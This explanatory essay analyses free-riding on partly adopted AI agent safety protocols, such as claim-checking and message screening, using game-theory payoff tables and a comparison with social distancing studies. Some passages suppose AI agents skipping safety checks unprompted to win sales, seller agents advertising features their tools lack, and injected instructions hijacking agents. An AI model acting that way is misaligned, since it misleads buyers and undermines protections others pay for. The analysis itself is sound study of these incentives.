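# Free-riding on partly adopted AI safety protocols, compared with social distancing

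## What partial adoption and free-riding mean for AI agents

Free-riding on AI safety protocols can arise wherever some AI agents follow a costly safety rule and others in the same place do not. For example, suppose ten shopping agents, programs that look for products on a customer's behalf, post claims on a shared marketplace board, such as that a kettle switches itself off or that a shop has it in stock. An agent earns a commission when a buyer acts on its post. Nine of the agents check every claim against the maker's data sheet and the shop's stock page before posting it, and pay for the computing time. The tenth posts without checking. Because most of what buyers read is true, they trust the whole board, including the tenth agent's posts. The tenth agent saves the cost of checking, and because it posts sooner, it may also pick up sales that one of the nine would have made.

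No marketplace works exactly like this, but shopping agents exist, and their use is growing fast from a very small base. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cited an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention firm Forter across the shops it serves, put agents' orders in the last days of November 2026 at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season.

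### Agents, operators and protocols

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a working definition of AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals and adapt as their inputs change. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and is responsible for it. Ten shops might each operate one of the agents in the marketplace, or a single firm might operate all ten and could order them to check their claims. When agents from separate organisations interact, no one organisation governs them all, as Solomon (2026) noted in *When AI agents interact*, a summary of research for the Australian AI Safety Institute.

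An operator can switch off the check to save money, and an agent instructed only to win more sales may leave it out unprompted. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses autonomy to distinguish a society of agents from a society of the firms that run them. The paper treats trading programs that execute a fixed strategy as a society of firms, because every pattern in the programs' behaviour results from a choice by one of the firms.

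A safety protocol is a rule that an agent or its operator can follow to lower the risk of harm. Following it means giving up something, such as money, time or business. (Engineers also use "protocol" for the technical standards through which some agents pay at online shops.) An agent or operator that follows the safety protocol is a complier, and one that doesn't follow it while others do is an abstainer. The share of compliers, x, runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.9 in the marketplace.

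### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, including those who did not pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it, and her walk leaves no less light for him. Buyers' trust in the board is similar in that no agent can keep the others from enjoying it, but a false post reduces that trust, as a fishing boat depletes a shared stock. Commissions are private goods, since each sale pays one agent. The abstainer can therefore gain both from the trust that all ten agents share and from sales that it can make only at another agent's expense.

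Free-riding means enjoying a public good without helping to provide it, as Sally does under Bob's streetlight. Experimenters often study it with a game. In the version used in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025), AI agents receive tokens and choose how many to put into a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among those who share it. The factor is greater than one but smaller than the number of players, so each token contributed returns more than one token to the group but less than one to the contributor. Each player does best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in, but if everyone does this, the pool stays empty.

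The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes the free-rider problem from free-riding itself. If the incentive not to contribute keeps everyone from producing a good, there is a free-rider problem but no free-riding. Agents can therefore free-ride on a safety protocol only if others comply with it. Agents can contribute through restraint, just as a factory contributes to clean air by limiting its own pollution. Many safety protocols work this way. The nine agents, for example, hold back posts they have not yet checked.

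An externality is an effect of a deal on people who took no part in it. It can be helpful, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, or harmful. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a setup much like the ten-agent marketplace, using ten real data tools for Amazon. Each tool has a seller agent that writes its description and whose only instruction is to get the tool chosen more often. If a seller agent advertises data that its tool does not return, it harms a buyer it never deals with, who picks the tool and gets no answer.

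An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. It can still leave everyone worse off than another outcome would. Suppose Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Neither pays, because paying alone would leave the payer 50 worse off. They go without a station, although splitting the bill would have left each of them 25 better off.

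### Helmets and brakes

How much a non-adopter can free-ride depends on whom the protocol protects. A bicycle helmet protects only its wearer, so a cyclist without one gains nothing from other cyclists' helmets. Good brakes protect the driver and other road users, so a driver with worn brakes still benefits from the good brakes on other cars.

A protocol can provide self-protection, which benefits the agent following it, and protection of others. Most protocols provide some of both. Solomon advises organisations whose agents deal with anonymous outsiders to limit what those agents can reach inside the organisation, in case somebody attacks or manipulates them. This is mostly self-protection. Checking claims before posting them mostly benefits buyers and the other nine agents, though the agent that checks also avoids some refunds and complaints. An agent that abstains from a protocol gives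 up the self-protection but still benefits from whatever protection the compliers provide.

### The finding from social distancing

The comparison with distancing comes from a simulation of people walking in a closed space. Sajjadi, Hashemi and Ghanbarnejad (2021), in *Social distancing in pedestrian dynamics and its effect on disease spreading*, found that exposure to infection fell drastically when even a minority of walkers, the potentially infectious ones, kept their distance. There was then less exposure for everyone else to prevent by distancing.

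Applied to AI agents, the result suggests that once the few riskiest agents follow a protocol, the rest could skip it and keep the saving with little harm to anyone. But the finding concerns exposure to infection, and how little an agent's compliance would add to common safety does not determine whether the agent profits by skipping the protocol. A walker who ignores distancing in a fairly safe crowd may gain nothing worth having, while an agent whose checks matter a great deal to buyers may still earn more by dropping them.

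### What it means for an abstainer to come out ahead

To ask whether abstainers profit from other agents' compliance is to ask several things at once, and the answers can differ:

1. Does the abstainer do better than the compliers around it?
2. Is its lead larger than the cost it saved?
3. Does the lead grow or shrink as more agents comply?

The abstainer's lead is its payoff (total gains minus total losses) minus the payoff of a complier at the same share of compliers. Suppose checking costs each of the nine agents 2 euros a day. If the tenth agent ends the day exactly 2 euros ahead of them, it has saved only the cost of checking, and all ten have benefited equally from the buyers' trust. If it ends 5 euros ahead, the other 3 euros came from somewhere else, most likely from sales that the nine would otherwise have made. If it ends 1 euro ahead, it has lost part of its saving, perhaps to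 refunds that a check would have prevented. If the refunds cost more than the checks, it finishes behind the others.

Comparing an abstainer's lead with its saving matters because the two raise different concerns. An abstainer that only saves the cost of complying leaves the compliers no worse off than if it had stayed off the board, as long as its unchecked posts do not damage the board. If it takes the compliers' customers, they lose that business on top of the direct cost of complying.

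The lead could plausibly grow or shrink as x rises. When nearly everyone checks, buyers may stop looking closely, so that an unchecked post sells as well as a checked one. But a lone abstainer is also easier to spot, and buyers or the marketplace may start to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses policing as an example of an incentive that reverses. Someone may be tempted not to pay for a police force that millions of others already fund, yet where there is no police at all, the same person may do well to join a local group of volunteers. If safety protocols for AI agents work like that, early adopters have self-interested reasons to comply, and the temptation to abstain grows as adoption spreads. If the lead instead shrinks as x rises and eventually turns negative, adoption that reaches that point could continue to completion without outside help.

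### Counting the share of compliers

The figure of 0.9 for the marketplace comes from counting agents, but the same behaviour gives different figures if we count operators or claims. Suppose one firm operates eight of the nine agents that check, a second firm operates the ninth, and a third operates the abstainer. Two of the three operators then comply, so x is about 0.67. Suppose also that the abstainer, which spends no time on checking, posts as many claims as the other nine agents combined. Only half of the claims on the board have then been checked, so x is 0.5 when measured by claims.

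Real populations can be far more lopsided. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, reported more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it had gained access to the site's database and found only 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script. A few operators could therefore make a population look larger and more independent than it was, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned in *Lessons from Moltbook*. One operator with thousands of complying agents could likewise make adoption of a protocol look nearly complete.

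Most of the registered agents were also silent. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that about 185,000 of them, or some 12%, posted or commented in the site's first eight months. Among the agents that posted during the 60 days that *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers, the busiest 1% wrote 31.7% of all posts, while 28.7% posted exactly once. If only the busiest 1% had adopted a rule against posting unchecked claims, x would have been 0.01 measured by agents and about 0.32 measured by posts.

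Shopping agents show a different kind of concentration. In the week to November 29, 2026, Meta's agent Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. The rest came from the agent Instinct, Google and a second OpenAI product. If the companies count as the operators and only Meta adopted a protocol, one operator in five would comply, and compliers would place more than half of the orders. One could also argue that each customer who sets up a Muse account is the operator, which would make the share of operators complying quite different.

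The right unit to count depends on the question. Activity tracks harm to buyers most closely, because a false claim does its damage whoever posted it. Operators are usually the better unit for studying the incentive to abstain, since they pay for compliance and keep what abstaining brings in. Agents are the easiest to count and, on a site with open registration, the easiest to multiply. The choice of unit can also determine whether there is any free-riding to study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which persist over time, but seems not to be one among individuals. The people who burn the fuel and the people who suffer for it largely belong to different generations. Similarly, if a single firm operated all ten agents in the marketplace, the firm itself would lose any sales that the tenth took from the other nine.

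## Calculating what an abstainer gains at each level of adoption

We can calculate what an abstainer gains by comparing what abstainers and compliers each earn as more agents comply. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this method for either-or choices whose results depend on how many other people choose the same way. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did. One of them had told *Newsweek* that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

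### Drawing the two curves

Let k be the number of compliers in a group, so x is k divided by the size of the group. When k agents comply, each complier earns C(k) and each abstainer earns A(k). Plotting both against k gives two curves.

The abstainer's lead is the vertical distance between the curves at the same k, or A(k) − C(k). The gain from switching is different because a complier that stops complying reduces the number of compliers by one. Its payoff changes from C(k) to A(k − 1), so it gains A(k − 1) − C(k). The lead exceeds this gain by A(k) − A(k − 1), the benefit one complier provides to an abstainer. This difference is usually negligible among thousands of agents but can be large among ten.

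The horizontal axis in Schelling's own diagrams counts only the other people who comply. At 3 on that axis, one curve shows what a person earns by becoming the fourth complier, and the other shows what that person earns by staying out. The gap between the curves is therefore the gain from switching, not the lead. Researchers who build games for AI agents still draw these diagrams. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), for example, used them in *OpenSocialJax* to confirm that both of their games set individual gain against the common good.

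The curves also show which way adoption will move. Compliers have a reason to leave where the gain from switching to abstaining is positive, and abstainers have a reason to join where it is negative. If the curves cross, and complying is better below the crossing point while abstaining is better above it, adoption moves towards that point and stalls there. If the reverse is true, the crossing point is a tipping point, and adoption falls when it starts below that point and rises when it starts above.

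These predictions assume that agents can see what others are doing and adjust to it. Schelling warned that this is a special case, and often an especially easy one. For instance, an operator may know how often its agent encounters fraud without knowing how many other agents check for it.

### A benefit that reaches everyone equally

In the token game that experimenters use to study free-riding, every contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff. Economists call it the linear public-goods game because each payoff curve is a straight line. Suppose each of the ten marketplace agents can pay 10 to check its claims, and each agent that checks raises buyers' trust enough to bring in 3 for every agent, including itself. If k agents check, each of them earns 3k − 10 and each abstainer earns 3k.

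| Compliers | A complier earns | An abstainer earns | Abstainer's lead | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | no abstainers | – | 7 |

The abstainer's lead is always 10, the amount it saves by not checking. The gain from switching is always 7, because a complier that stops checking saves 10 but loses the 3 that its own check brought in. Since this gain is positive, each agent does better by abstaining whatever the others do. All ten therefore end up with nothing, although they would earn 20 each if they all complied.

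Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, gave a general formula for games like this one. When complying always costs the same, the incentive to comply is the extra benefit that one more complier brings to itself minus that cost. In the linear game the extra benefit never changes, so neither does the incentive. (They calculate the gain from starting to comply, so their figure for this example would be −7.)

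Compliers can benefit before everyone joins. One complier loses 7, but four compliers earn 2 each, which is better than the zero they would earn if nobody complied. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls the smallest number of compliers who benefit in this way the minimum viable coalition size. Here it is four, though each of the four would still gain 7 by leaving. The minimum can depend on the size of the group. If each check brings in a fixed total of 30 for all agents to share, doubling the group to twenty agents cuts each agent's share to 1.5 and raises the minimum to seven.

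In the linear game, the abstainer takes nothing from the compliers. Suppose instead that checking delays each complier's posts and costs it sales worth 2, which the abstainers divide equally. With five compliers, each abstainer gains 2 in extra sales and its lead is 14. With nine compliers, the only abstainer gains 18 and its lead is 30, three times the cost it saved. Schelling described a similar effect in whaling. If no new ships can enter the business, a ship outside the agreement can take more whales as more whalers limit their catch. AI developers racing to release a product may face the same incentive.

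### A protocol that protects the agent following it

Self-protection gives an agent a reason to comply even when nobody else does, but this reason can weaken as adoption spreads. Suppose attackers hide instructions in messages to hijack AI agents, and each hijacked agent passes the instructions on. An agent can screen its incoming messages, which lowers its payoff by 10 but halves its risk of losing 100. If x is the share of agents that screen, an agent that doesn't screen faces a risk of 0.4 − 0.3x, which falls from 40% when no agents screen towards 10% as more of them do.

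In a large population, an abstainer can expect to lose 100 × (0.4 − 0.3x), or 40 − 30x. A complier pays 10 for screening and has half that expected loss, so its total cost is 30 − 15x. The abstainer's lead is the complier's cost minus its own:

10 − 50 × (0.4 − 0.3x) = 15x − 10

The 10 on the left is what the abstainer saves by not screening, and the amount subtracted from it is the protection the abstainer gives up.

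| Share of compliers | Cost to an abstainer | Cost to a complier | Abstainer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 1/3 | 30 | 25 | −5 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The first agents to screen their messages benefit from doing so, so adoption starts without outside help. It stalls when two thirds of agents comply, because abstaining then costs no more than complying. At that point the average cost per agent is 20, compared with 15 under full compliance. An agent that left a fully compliant population would cut its cost from 15 to 10 (last row), so full compliance does not last unless something else sustains it.

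At the stalling point, one more agent that screened its messages would gain nothing but would save the other agents a total of 20. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* describes vaccination similarly, with free-riding appearing when the drawbacks of a vaccination outweigh its benefit to the person vaccinated but not its total benefit to everyone.

Schelling posed a puzzle about vaccination that also involves two thirds. Suppose health officials weigh the disease against the hazards of the vaccine and announce that two thirds of the population should get vaccinated. They add that once this many people have done so, it is better to be unvaccinated. Schelling asked readers what they would then choose for their own children. Two thirds is the best level for the population in that puzzle, so the difficulty is deciding who may abstain. In the screening example, full compliance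 is best, and two thirds is the level at which self-interest no longer motivates compliance.

Making the protocol better at protecting others may not help. Suppose an update stops screened agents from passing attacks on, so that an unscreened agent's risk becomes 0.4 − 0.4x. Everyone is now safer at any given level of adoption above zero. But adoption stops at one half instead of two thirds, because agents stop joining once the risk without screening falls to 20%, where screening saves only what it costs. The average cost therefore remains 20. *An Analytical Approach to the Adoption of Asymmetric Bidirectional Firewalls* (2012) found a related effect in a model of internet providers, in which making firewalls better at blocking outgoing threats could reduce the number of providers that adopted them.

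Real agents also differ in what a protocol costs them. Suppose the cost of screening is spread evenly from 0 to 20 across the population instead of being 10 for everyone. When a share x of agents already screen, screening saves an agent 20 − 15x, so it screens if its own cost is lower than that. This is true for a share 1 − 0.75x of agents, which equals x at about 0.57, so adoption stalls at about 57%. Schelling handled differing preferences the same way, by asking how many people would want to comply at each level of adoption.

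The choice to distance during an epidemic can have much the same structure. *Statistical dynamics of social distancing in SARS-CoV-2 as a differential game* (von Csefalvay, 2020) models this choice. People who distance take a fixed loss and avoid infection entirely, while those who don't face a risk of illness that depends partly on how many others distance. Screening in the example above is less protective because it only halves the risk.

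How the benefit of protection changes as others adopt it can depend on how well the protection works. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) models computers that can be attacked directly or infected by a neighbour. If protected computers cannot catch infections, the benefit of protection falls steadily as others adopt it, as in the screening example. Imperfect protection can instead produce a pattern like that of a benefit with a threshold.

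### A benefit that needs a minimum number of compliers

Some protocols achieve nothing until enough agents follow them. Suppose the marketplace suspends a fraudulent seller once six of the ten agents have reported it. An agent loses 10 by investigating and reporting the seller, and every agent gains 60 from the suspension, whether or not it sent a report.

With five reports, each reporting agent loses 10 and the others lose nothing. With six, each reporting agent earns 50 and the others earn 60. Each further report takes 10 from its sender and adds no benefit. An abstainer therefore finishes 10 ahead of each complier, however many comply, as in the linear game.

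A complier who stops reporting also gains 10, except when there are exactly six compliers. If one of the six stops, the seller stays on the marketplace and that agent's payoff falls from 50 to zero, a gain of −50. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which nobody reports the seller and one in which exactly six agents do and the other four free-ride. The payoffs do not determine which four.

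Schelling gave the example of a committee meeting. Attending is a waste of time if too few members come to form a quorum, and unnecessary if plenty of members are coming anyway. When turnout is between these levels, one person's attendance can make enough of a difference to justify the trip.

An agent's best choice depends on the threshold. If one report were enough, an agent would send it only if it expected no other agent to do so. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) found this pattern in a game about clearing snowdrifts, where a player does best to clear snow only if nobody else will. If all ten reports were necessary, each agent's report would decide the outcome once the other nine had reported. Full compliance and universal abstention would then both be equilibria.

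An agent often has to decide before it knows what the others will do. The approach of Peña and colleagues is to imagine a large population from which groups form at random, and to ask how likely an agent is to be decisive. If a share x of the population sends reports, the probability that exactly five of an agent's nine partners do so is:

126 × x⁵ × (1 − x)⁴

An agent loses 10 by reporting and gains 60 from the suspension, so reporting is worthwhile only if this probability exceeds one in six, which it does when x is between about 0.40 and 0.70. The lower figure is a tipping point. Below it, an agent is unlikely to find five partners who will report, and reporting dies out. Above it, reporting spreads until about 70% of agents report, when one more is rarely needed. If the suspension were worth only 30, the probability would have to exceed one in three. It never rises above 26%, so no level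 of reporting would sustain itself.

At adoption levels between 40% and 70%, agents that report earn more on average than agents that don't, even though abstainers earn 10 more than reporters in every group that contains both. This is because an agent that reports is more likely to be in a group that reaches six reports, since it supplies one of them.

Lelarge's model produces a similar pattern without a fixed threshold. In one of his examples, a computer has ten neighbours on average. An infected neighbour passes on the infection 50% of the time if the computer is unprotected and 10% of the time if it is protected. An unprotected computer also has a 1% chance of being attacked directly. When no other computer is protected, infection is so common that a protected computer will probably catch it anyway. According to Lelarge's equations, protection then lowers the risk by about 36 percentage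 points. It lowers the risk by about 53 points when 90% of computers are protected, but by only 1 point when all the others are protected.

If an infection costs 100 and protection costs 40, protecting a computer is worth the cost only when between about 25% and about 97% of the others have protection. The first users to protect their computers would lose money, so adoption may never begin. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) reached a similar conclusion about imperfect protection and suggested that this might help explain why people invest too little in internet security.

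### A benefit reserved for compliers

The incentives change again if compliers can keep most of the benefit for themselves. Economists call a benefit open only to members a club good. In a modified version of the linear game, each check still brings 3 to every complier but only 1 to every abstainer. This could happen if the marketplace put a badge on posts by agents that check their claims and buyers preferred posts with a badge. A complier still earns 3k − 10, but an abstainer now earns k.

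| Compliers | A complier earns | An abstainer earns | Abstainer's lead | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | 17 | 9 | −8 | −9 |

An abstainer's lead over a complier falls by 2 with each additional complier and reaches zero at five compliers, or x = 0.5. This would be the tipping point in a large population with the same payoffs at each share. In a group of ten, the tipping point comes slightly earlier. When four agents comply, an abstainer earns 4 but would earn 5 by becoming the fifth complier. The incentive to join grows with each further complier, until all ten comply and earn 20 each. A lone complier loses 7 and would do better to stop complying.

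The group can therefore settle at either extreme. Schelling pointed out that people may get stuck at the worse of two such outcomes, with everyone waiting for the others to move. Talking may be enough to get them out, since nobody has a reason to abstain once they expect the others to comply. In this example, four agents that agree to start together earn 2 each even if nobody follows. One of the four could still earn slightly more by dropping out, but not once a fifth agent joins.

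*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) measured a similar incentive in a simulated game in which each player either paddles or flails. A player who joined three paddlers and two flailers earned an average of about 800 points by paddling and about 490 by flailing. The gain from flailing instead of paddling was therefore about −310 points.

Few safety protocols are likely to benefit only those who adopt them. Lelarge contrasts security software, which makes the network safer for everyone, with fax machines, which make the network more useful only to other owners. But a tipping point can still exist when abstainers get some of the benefit. In the badge example, abstainers receive a third of what compliers receive from each check, and compliance still takes over once enough agents have started.

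### Four shapes and two common errors

The four examples produce different incentives as the number of compliers rises:

| Kind of benefit | Abstainer's lead | Gain from switching | Where adoption settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone, with the same addition from each complier | Constant | Constant | Nobody complies |
| Self-protection that matters less as others comply | Rising | Rising | Partway |
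| Equal for everyone, but only above a minimum number of compliers | Constant within a group | Constant except at the threshold, where it drops and the incentive to comply peaks | Nobody complies, or just enough agents do |
| Mostly reserved for compliers and growing with their number | Falling | Falling | Nobody complies, or everybody does |

Guo and colleagues use the word "fear" for an incentive to abstain when few others comply, and "greed" for an incentive to abstain when most others do. The linear game and the reporting game have both. The screening example has only greed, since the first agents to comply benefit, and the badge example has only fear. An agent that abstains out of fear may comply once it is confident that others will, while one that abstains out of greed needs a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for abstaining.

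An abstainer's payoff can rise without its lead over compliers rising, though the two are often confused. The abstainer's payoff rises with adoption in all four examples. In the linear game it rises from 3 with one complier to 27 with nine, but the compliers' payoff also rises by 24, so the lead does not change. In the badge example the abstainer's payoff rises from 1 to 9, while its lead of 8 becomes a deficit of 8. A claim that free-riders profit more as a protocol spreads therefore needs figures for the compliers as well.

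Another error is to treat an abstainer's lead over those who pay as its gain from switching to abstention, which can be seriously misleading in small groups. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three AI agents choose whether to pay 10 into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. In all three versions, an abstainer finishes 10 ahead of any agent that paid. But an agent that pays gets back a third of its own multiplied payment, so it would gain only 6.33, 3.33 or 0.33 by abstaining, depending on the multiplier. The incentive to abstain is 19 times as large in the first version as in the last, though the lead is the same. With a multiplier above 3, an agent that stopped paying would lose money and still finish ahead of those that paid.

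The difference between an abstainer's lead over the contributors and its gain from not contributing shrinks as the group grows. In the seven-agent game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where the multiplier was 1.6, suppose all seven share one pool and six each contribute all 20 of their tokens. If the seventh keeps its 20 tokens, it finishes 20 ahead of the others but only about 15.4 better off than if it had contributed. In a group of 1,000 with a multiplier of 2.9 and payments of 10, the lead would be 10 and the gain 9.97.

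Confusing the two can also lead an experimenter to forecast the wrong level of adoption. In the screening example, the lead reaches zero at two thirds, which would be between six and seven agents in a group of ten. If the same formulas apply to such a group, an agent that stops screening loses its own protection and also makes the group less safe, raising the risk an agent faces without screening by 3 percentage points. With eight compliers, stopping would raise an agent's cost from 18 to 19, so all eight continue, and adoption settles at eight. To measure the gain from switching, an experimenter therefore has to run the group again with one complier changed into an abstainer, rather than compare final scores within one group.

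## What the distancing studies measured and what they leave out

Most research on social distancing counts infections in the whole population and does not compare people who distance with people who don't, so readers can't use it to work out what advantage the second group has. The pedestrian simulation by Sajjadi and colleagues is a clear example.

### How the simulated walkers move and infect each other

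The simulation puts 100 or 180 people in a square room 30 metres on a side. Each walker heads for a random destination at a comfortable speed of 1.3 metres per second and picks a new one on arrival, much as shoppers wander around a mall. Three forces shape a walker's path: a pull towards the destination, a push away from the walls and a push away from any other walker within 3 metres. At a distance of r metres, the push away from another walker is:

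7 × σ × e^(−r/σ)

Here σ (sigma) is the intensity of the walker's distancing. Sajjadi and colleagues used 0.3 for ordinary walking, a value from earlier pedestrian research, and 1.5 for social distancing. When two walkers are one metre apart, the formula gives a push of about 0.07 when σ is 0.3 and 5.4 when σ is 1.5. The pull that starts a stationary walker moving towards its destination is 2.6, so at that range an ordinary walker hardly swerves, while a distancing walker turns aside.

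Distancing also slows people down, because they brake and change course more often. This lost speed is the drawback of distancing in this model. At an intensity of 1.5, walkers keep more than a metre apart and still average over 0.7 metres per second.

One walker is infectious from the start. Every tenth of a second, anyone within a metre of that walker has a 1% chance of catching the infection, so ten seconds at that distance carries a risk of about 63%. The infectious walker can also contaminate the floor, which may infect people who step there later. People who catch the infection do not pass it on, because people rarely stay in a crowded place long enough to become infectious.

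### What distancing did to exposure

Sajjadi and colleagues measured exposure risk, the fraction of walkers who had caught the infection after ten simulated minutes. When everyone distanced instead of walking normally, this fraction was 0.181 lower in the crowd of 100 (about 18 fewer infections) and 0.207 lower in the crowd of 180 (about 37 fewer).

The benefit of distancing depended on how the disease spread. Distancing steadily reduced infection from person to person, but mild distancing slightly increased infection from the contaminated floor, partly because people who had escaped direct infection could still catch the disease that way. When the contamination was very infectious, distancing made little difference because most people caught the disease anyway.

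To study partial adoption, Sajjadi and colleagues divided the 100 walkers into a distancing group and an ordinary group and varied the size of each. In one set of runs the infectious walker always belonged to the ordinary group, and in the other it always distanced. Exposure fell linearly in both sets as more walkers distanced, but it started much lower and fell less steeply when the infectious walker was distancing.

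The "minority" in the paper's main conclusion is thus a single walker in a hundred. The other half of the conclusion, that distancing becomes less effective when the rest of the population practises it, is about the whole crowd, where each additional distancer prevents fewer infections than the last. The abstract Sajjadi and colleagues published in *Physical Review E* in 2021 has the same conclusion as their preprint, in nearly the same words.

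### Why these results give no abstainer's lead

Sajjadi and colleagues did not report infections separately for distancing and ordinary walkers. They also did not compare the two groups' speeds, because they measured speed only in crowds where everyone distanced with the same intensity. Their results therefore don't show whether an ordinary walker in a mostly distancing crowd runs a higher risk of infection than its neighbours, or how much walking time it saves. The walkers also don't choose whether to distance.

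The force formula gives some reason to think an ordinary walker could do well. The push on each walker depends only on that walker's own σ, so when a distancer meets an ordinary walker, the distancer does nearly all the avoiding. The ordinary walker keeps most of its speed and still benefits from some of the extra space between them. Sajjadi and Hashemi released their code, so anyone could rerun the simulation and record speed and infections by group.

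The infectious walker has no selfish reason to distance, because it already has the disease. Distancing only slows it down, and the whole benefit goes to others. The other walkers cannot infect anyone during the ten minutes, so their distancing mainly protects themselves. We would expect the straight lines if each of these walkers lowered only their own risk, by the same amount however many others distanced. In that case, an ordinary walker could free-ride on the infectious walker's distancing but not on anyone else's. The lines alone don't prove this, because distancers also change how the crowd moves.

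### When anyone might be the infectious one

In a real crowd, people often don't know who is infectious. If the infectious walker is picked at random, the probability that they are a distancer equals the share of distancers, x. The expected number of infections is then a weighted average of the two straight lines, and this average is a curve.

Some made-up numbers, chosen to match the measured total of about 18, show its shape. Suppose that distancing by the infectious walker alone prevents 12 infections, and that distancing by all the others prevents another 6. If the infectious walker does not distance, suppose that distancing by all the others prevents 12. The expected number of infections prevented is:

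(1 − x) × 12x + x × (12 + 6x) = 24x − 6x²

| Share distancing | Prevented if the infectious walker does not distance | Prevented if it does | Expected number prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 13.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| 1 | – | 18 | 18 |

The first quarter of the crowd to distance prevents 5.6 infections, and the last quarter prevents only 3.4. Returns diminish whenever the second line is flatter than the first, as it is here. If the slopes were equal, the two lines would average to a straight line.

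The pattern also depends on who adopts first. Most of the benefit comes early if the people most likely to be infectious start distancing first. If they hold out until the end, distancing by everyone else prevents 12 infections, and preventing the last 6 depends on the final holdout distancing too.

If we also assume that each uninfected distancer lowers only their own risk, the example shows what an abstainer would give up. Distancing cuts a person's risk by 12 percentage points when almost nobody else distances, but by only 6 points when almost everyone does, because the infectious person is then probably keeping away too. If walking slowly is as unwelcome as a 10-point risk of infection, people stop joining once a third of the crowd distances. But even the last person in the crowd to join would prevent 0.12 infections on average, counting those they would cause if they turned out to be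 infectious. That outweighs the burden of walking slowly, which is equivalent to 0.10 infections, so the crowd would do best if everyone distanced. The abstainer's lead rises with adoption for the same reason as in the message-screening example, where adoption stalled at two thirds.

### Benefit to the population and benefit to one person

Over a whole epidemic, extra distancing also appears to benefit the population most when adoption is low. Von Csefalvay modelled 10,000 people, ten of them infected at the start, with values estimated for COVID-19. The average patient was infectious for 8.5 days and would infect 2.67 others in a population with no immunity. A small increase in distancing reduced the number of infectious people most when less than 20% of the population already distanced, and much less once half did.

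Von Csefalvay also concluded that distancing remains the best strategy unless it costs vastly more than the illness, but this does not follow for an individual. The paper's break-even formula compares the total cost of distancing with the total cost of illness among everyone who doesn't distance. One person deciding alone would compare the cost of distancing with their own risk of illness. When 20% of people distance, the formula's break-even cost is four times that person's. With the values above, the daily risk of infection in the paper's model never exceeds about 8%, so distancing for a day would be worthwhile to that person only if it cost less than about 8% of what the illness would.

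### Who distances in an experiment with payoffs

Experiments that pay people according to their choices make the two payoffs explicit. Gallo, Halatova and Langtry (2020), in *Fines and progressive ideology promote social distancing*, recruited 400 people in the United States in May 2020 to play a distancing game in groups of five. In each round, players chose whether to pay 35 points to distance. The computer then picked one player at random to be exposed first, who caught the disease with a 50% chance if distancing and for certain if not. The disease could then spread between connected players, except to or from those who were distancing. Everyone who stayed healthy received 100 points.

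A player who distances can fall ill only by being the first case, so distancing earns 55 points on average whatever the others do. The average for a player who doesn't distance depends on how many others do. The averages below follow from the rules when all five players are connected and the disease passes along each connection with 65% probability.

| Distancers | A distancer earns | An abstainer earns | Abstainer's lead | Gain from switching | Group total |
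|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.8 | – | – | 14 |
| 1 | 55 | 25.6 | −29.4 | −52.2 | 157 |
| 2 | 55 | 48.1 | −6.9 | −29.4 | 254 |
| 3 | 55 | 67 | 12 | −6.9 | 299 |
| 4 | 55 | 80 | 25 | 12 | 300 |
| 5 | 55 | – | – | 25 | 275 |

The first two players to distance finish ahead of those who abstain. With three distancers, the two abstainers are 12 points ahead, but a distancer who stopped would see their average fall from 55 to 48.1. Three is therefore the equilibrium, as Gallo and colleagues calculated, while four would be best for the group, by a single point out of 300. Abstainers can thus benefit from other people's distancing while barely reducing the group's total.

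The shortfall is larger when the disease is less contagious. If the disease passes along a connection only 15% of the time, a player earns about 62 points when nobody distances, so nobody has a selfish reason to start. The group would do best with two distancers, who would raise its total from 312 points to 330.

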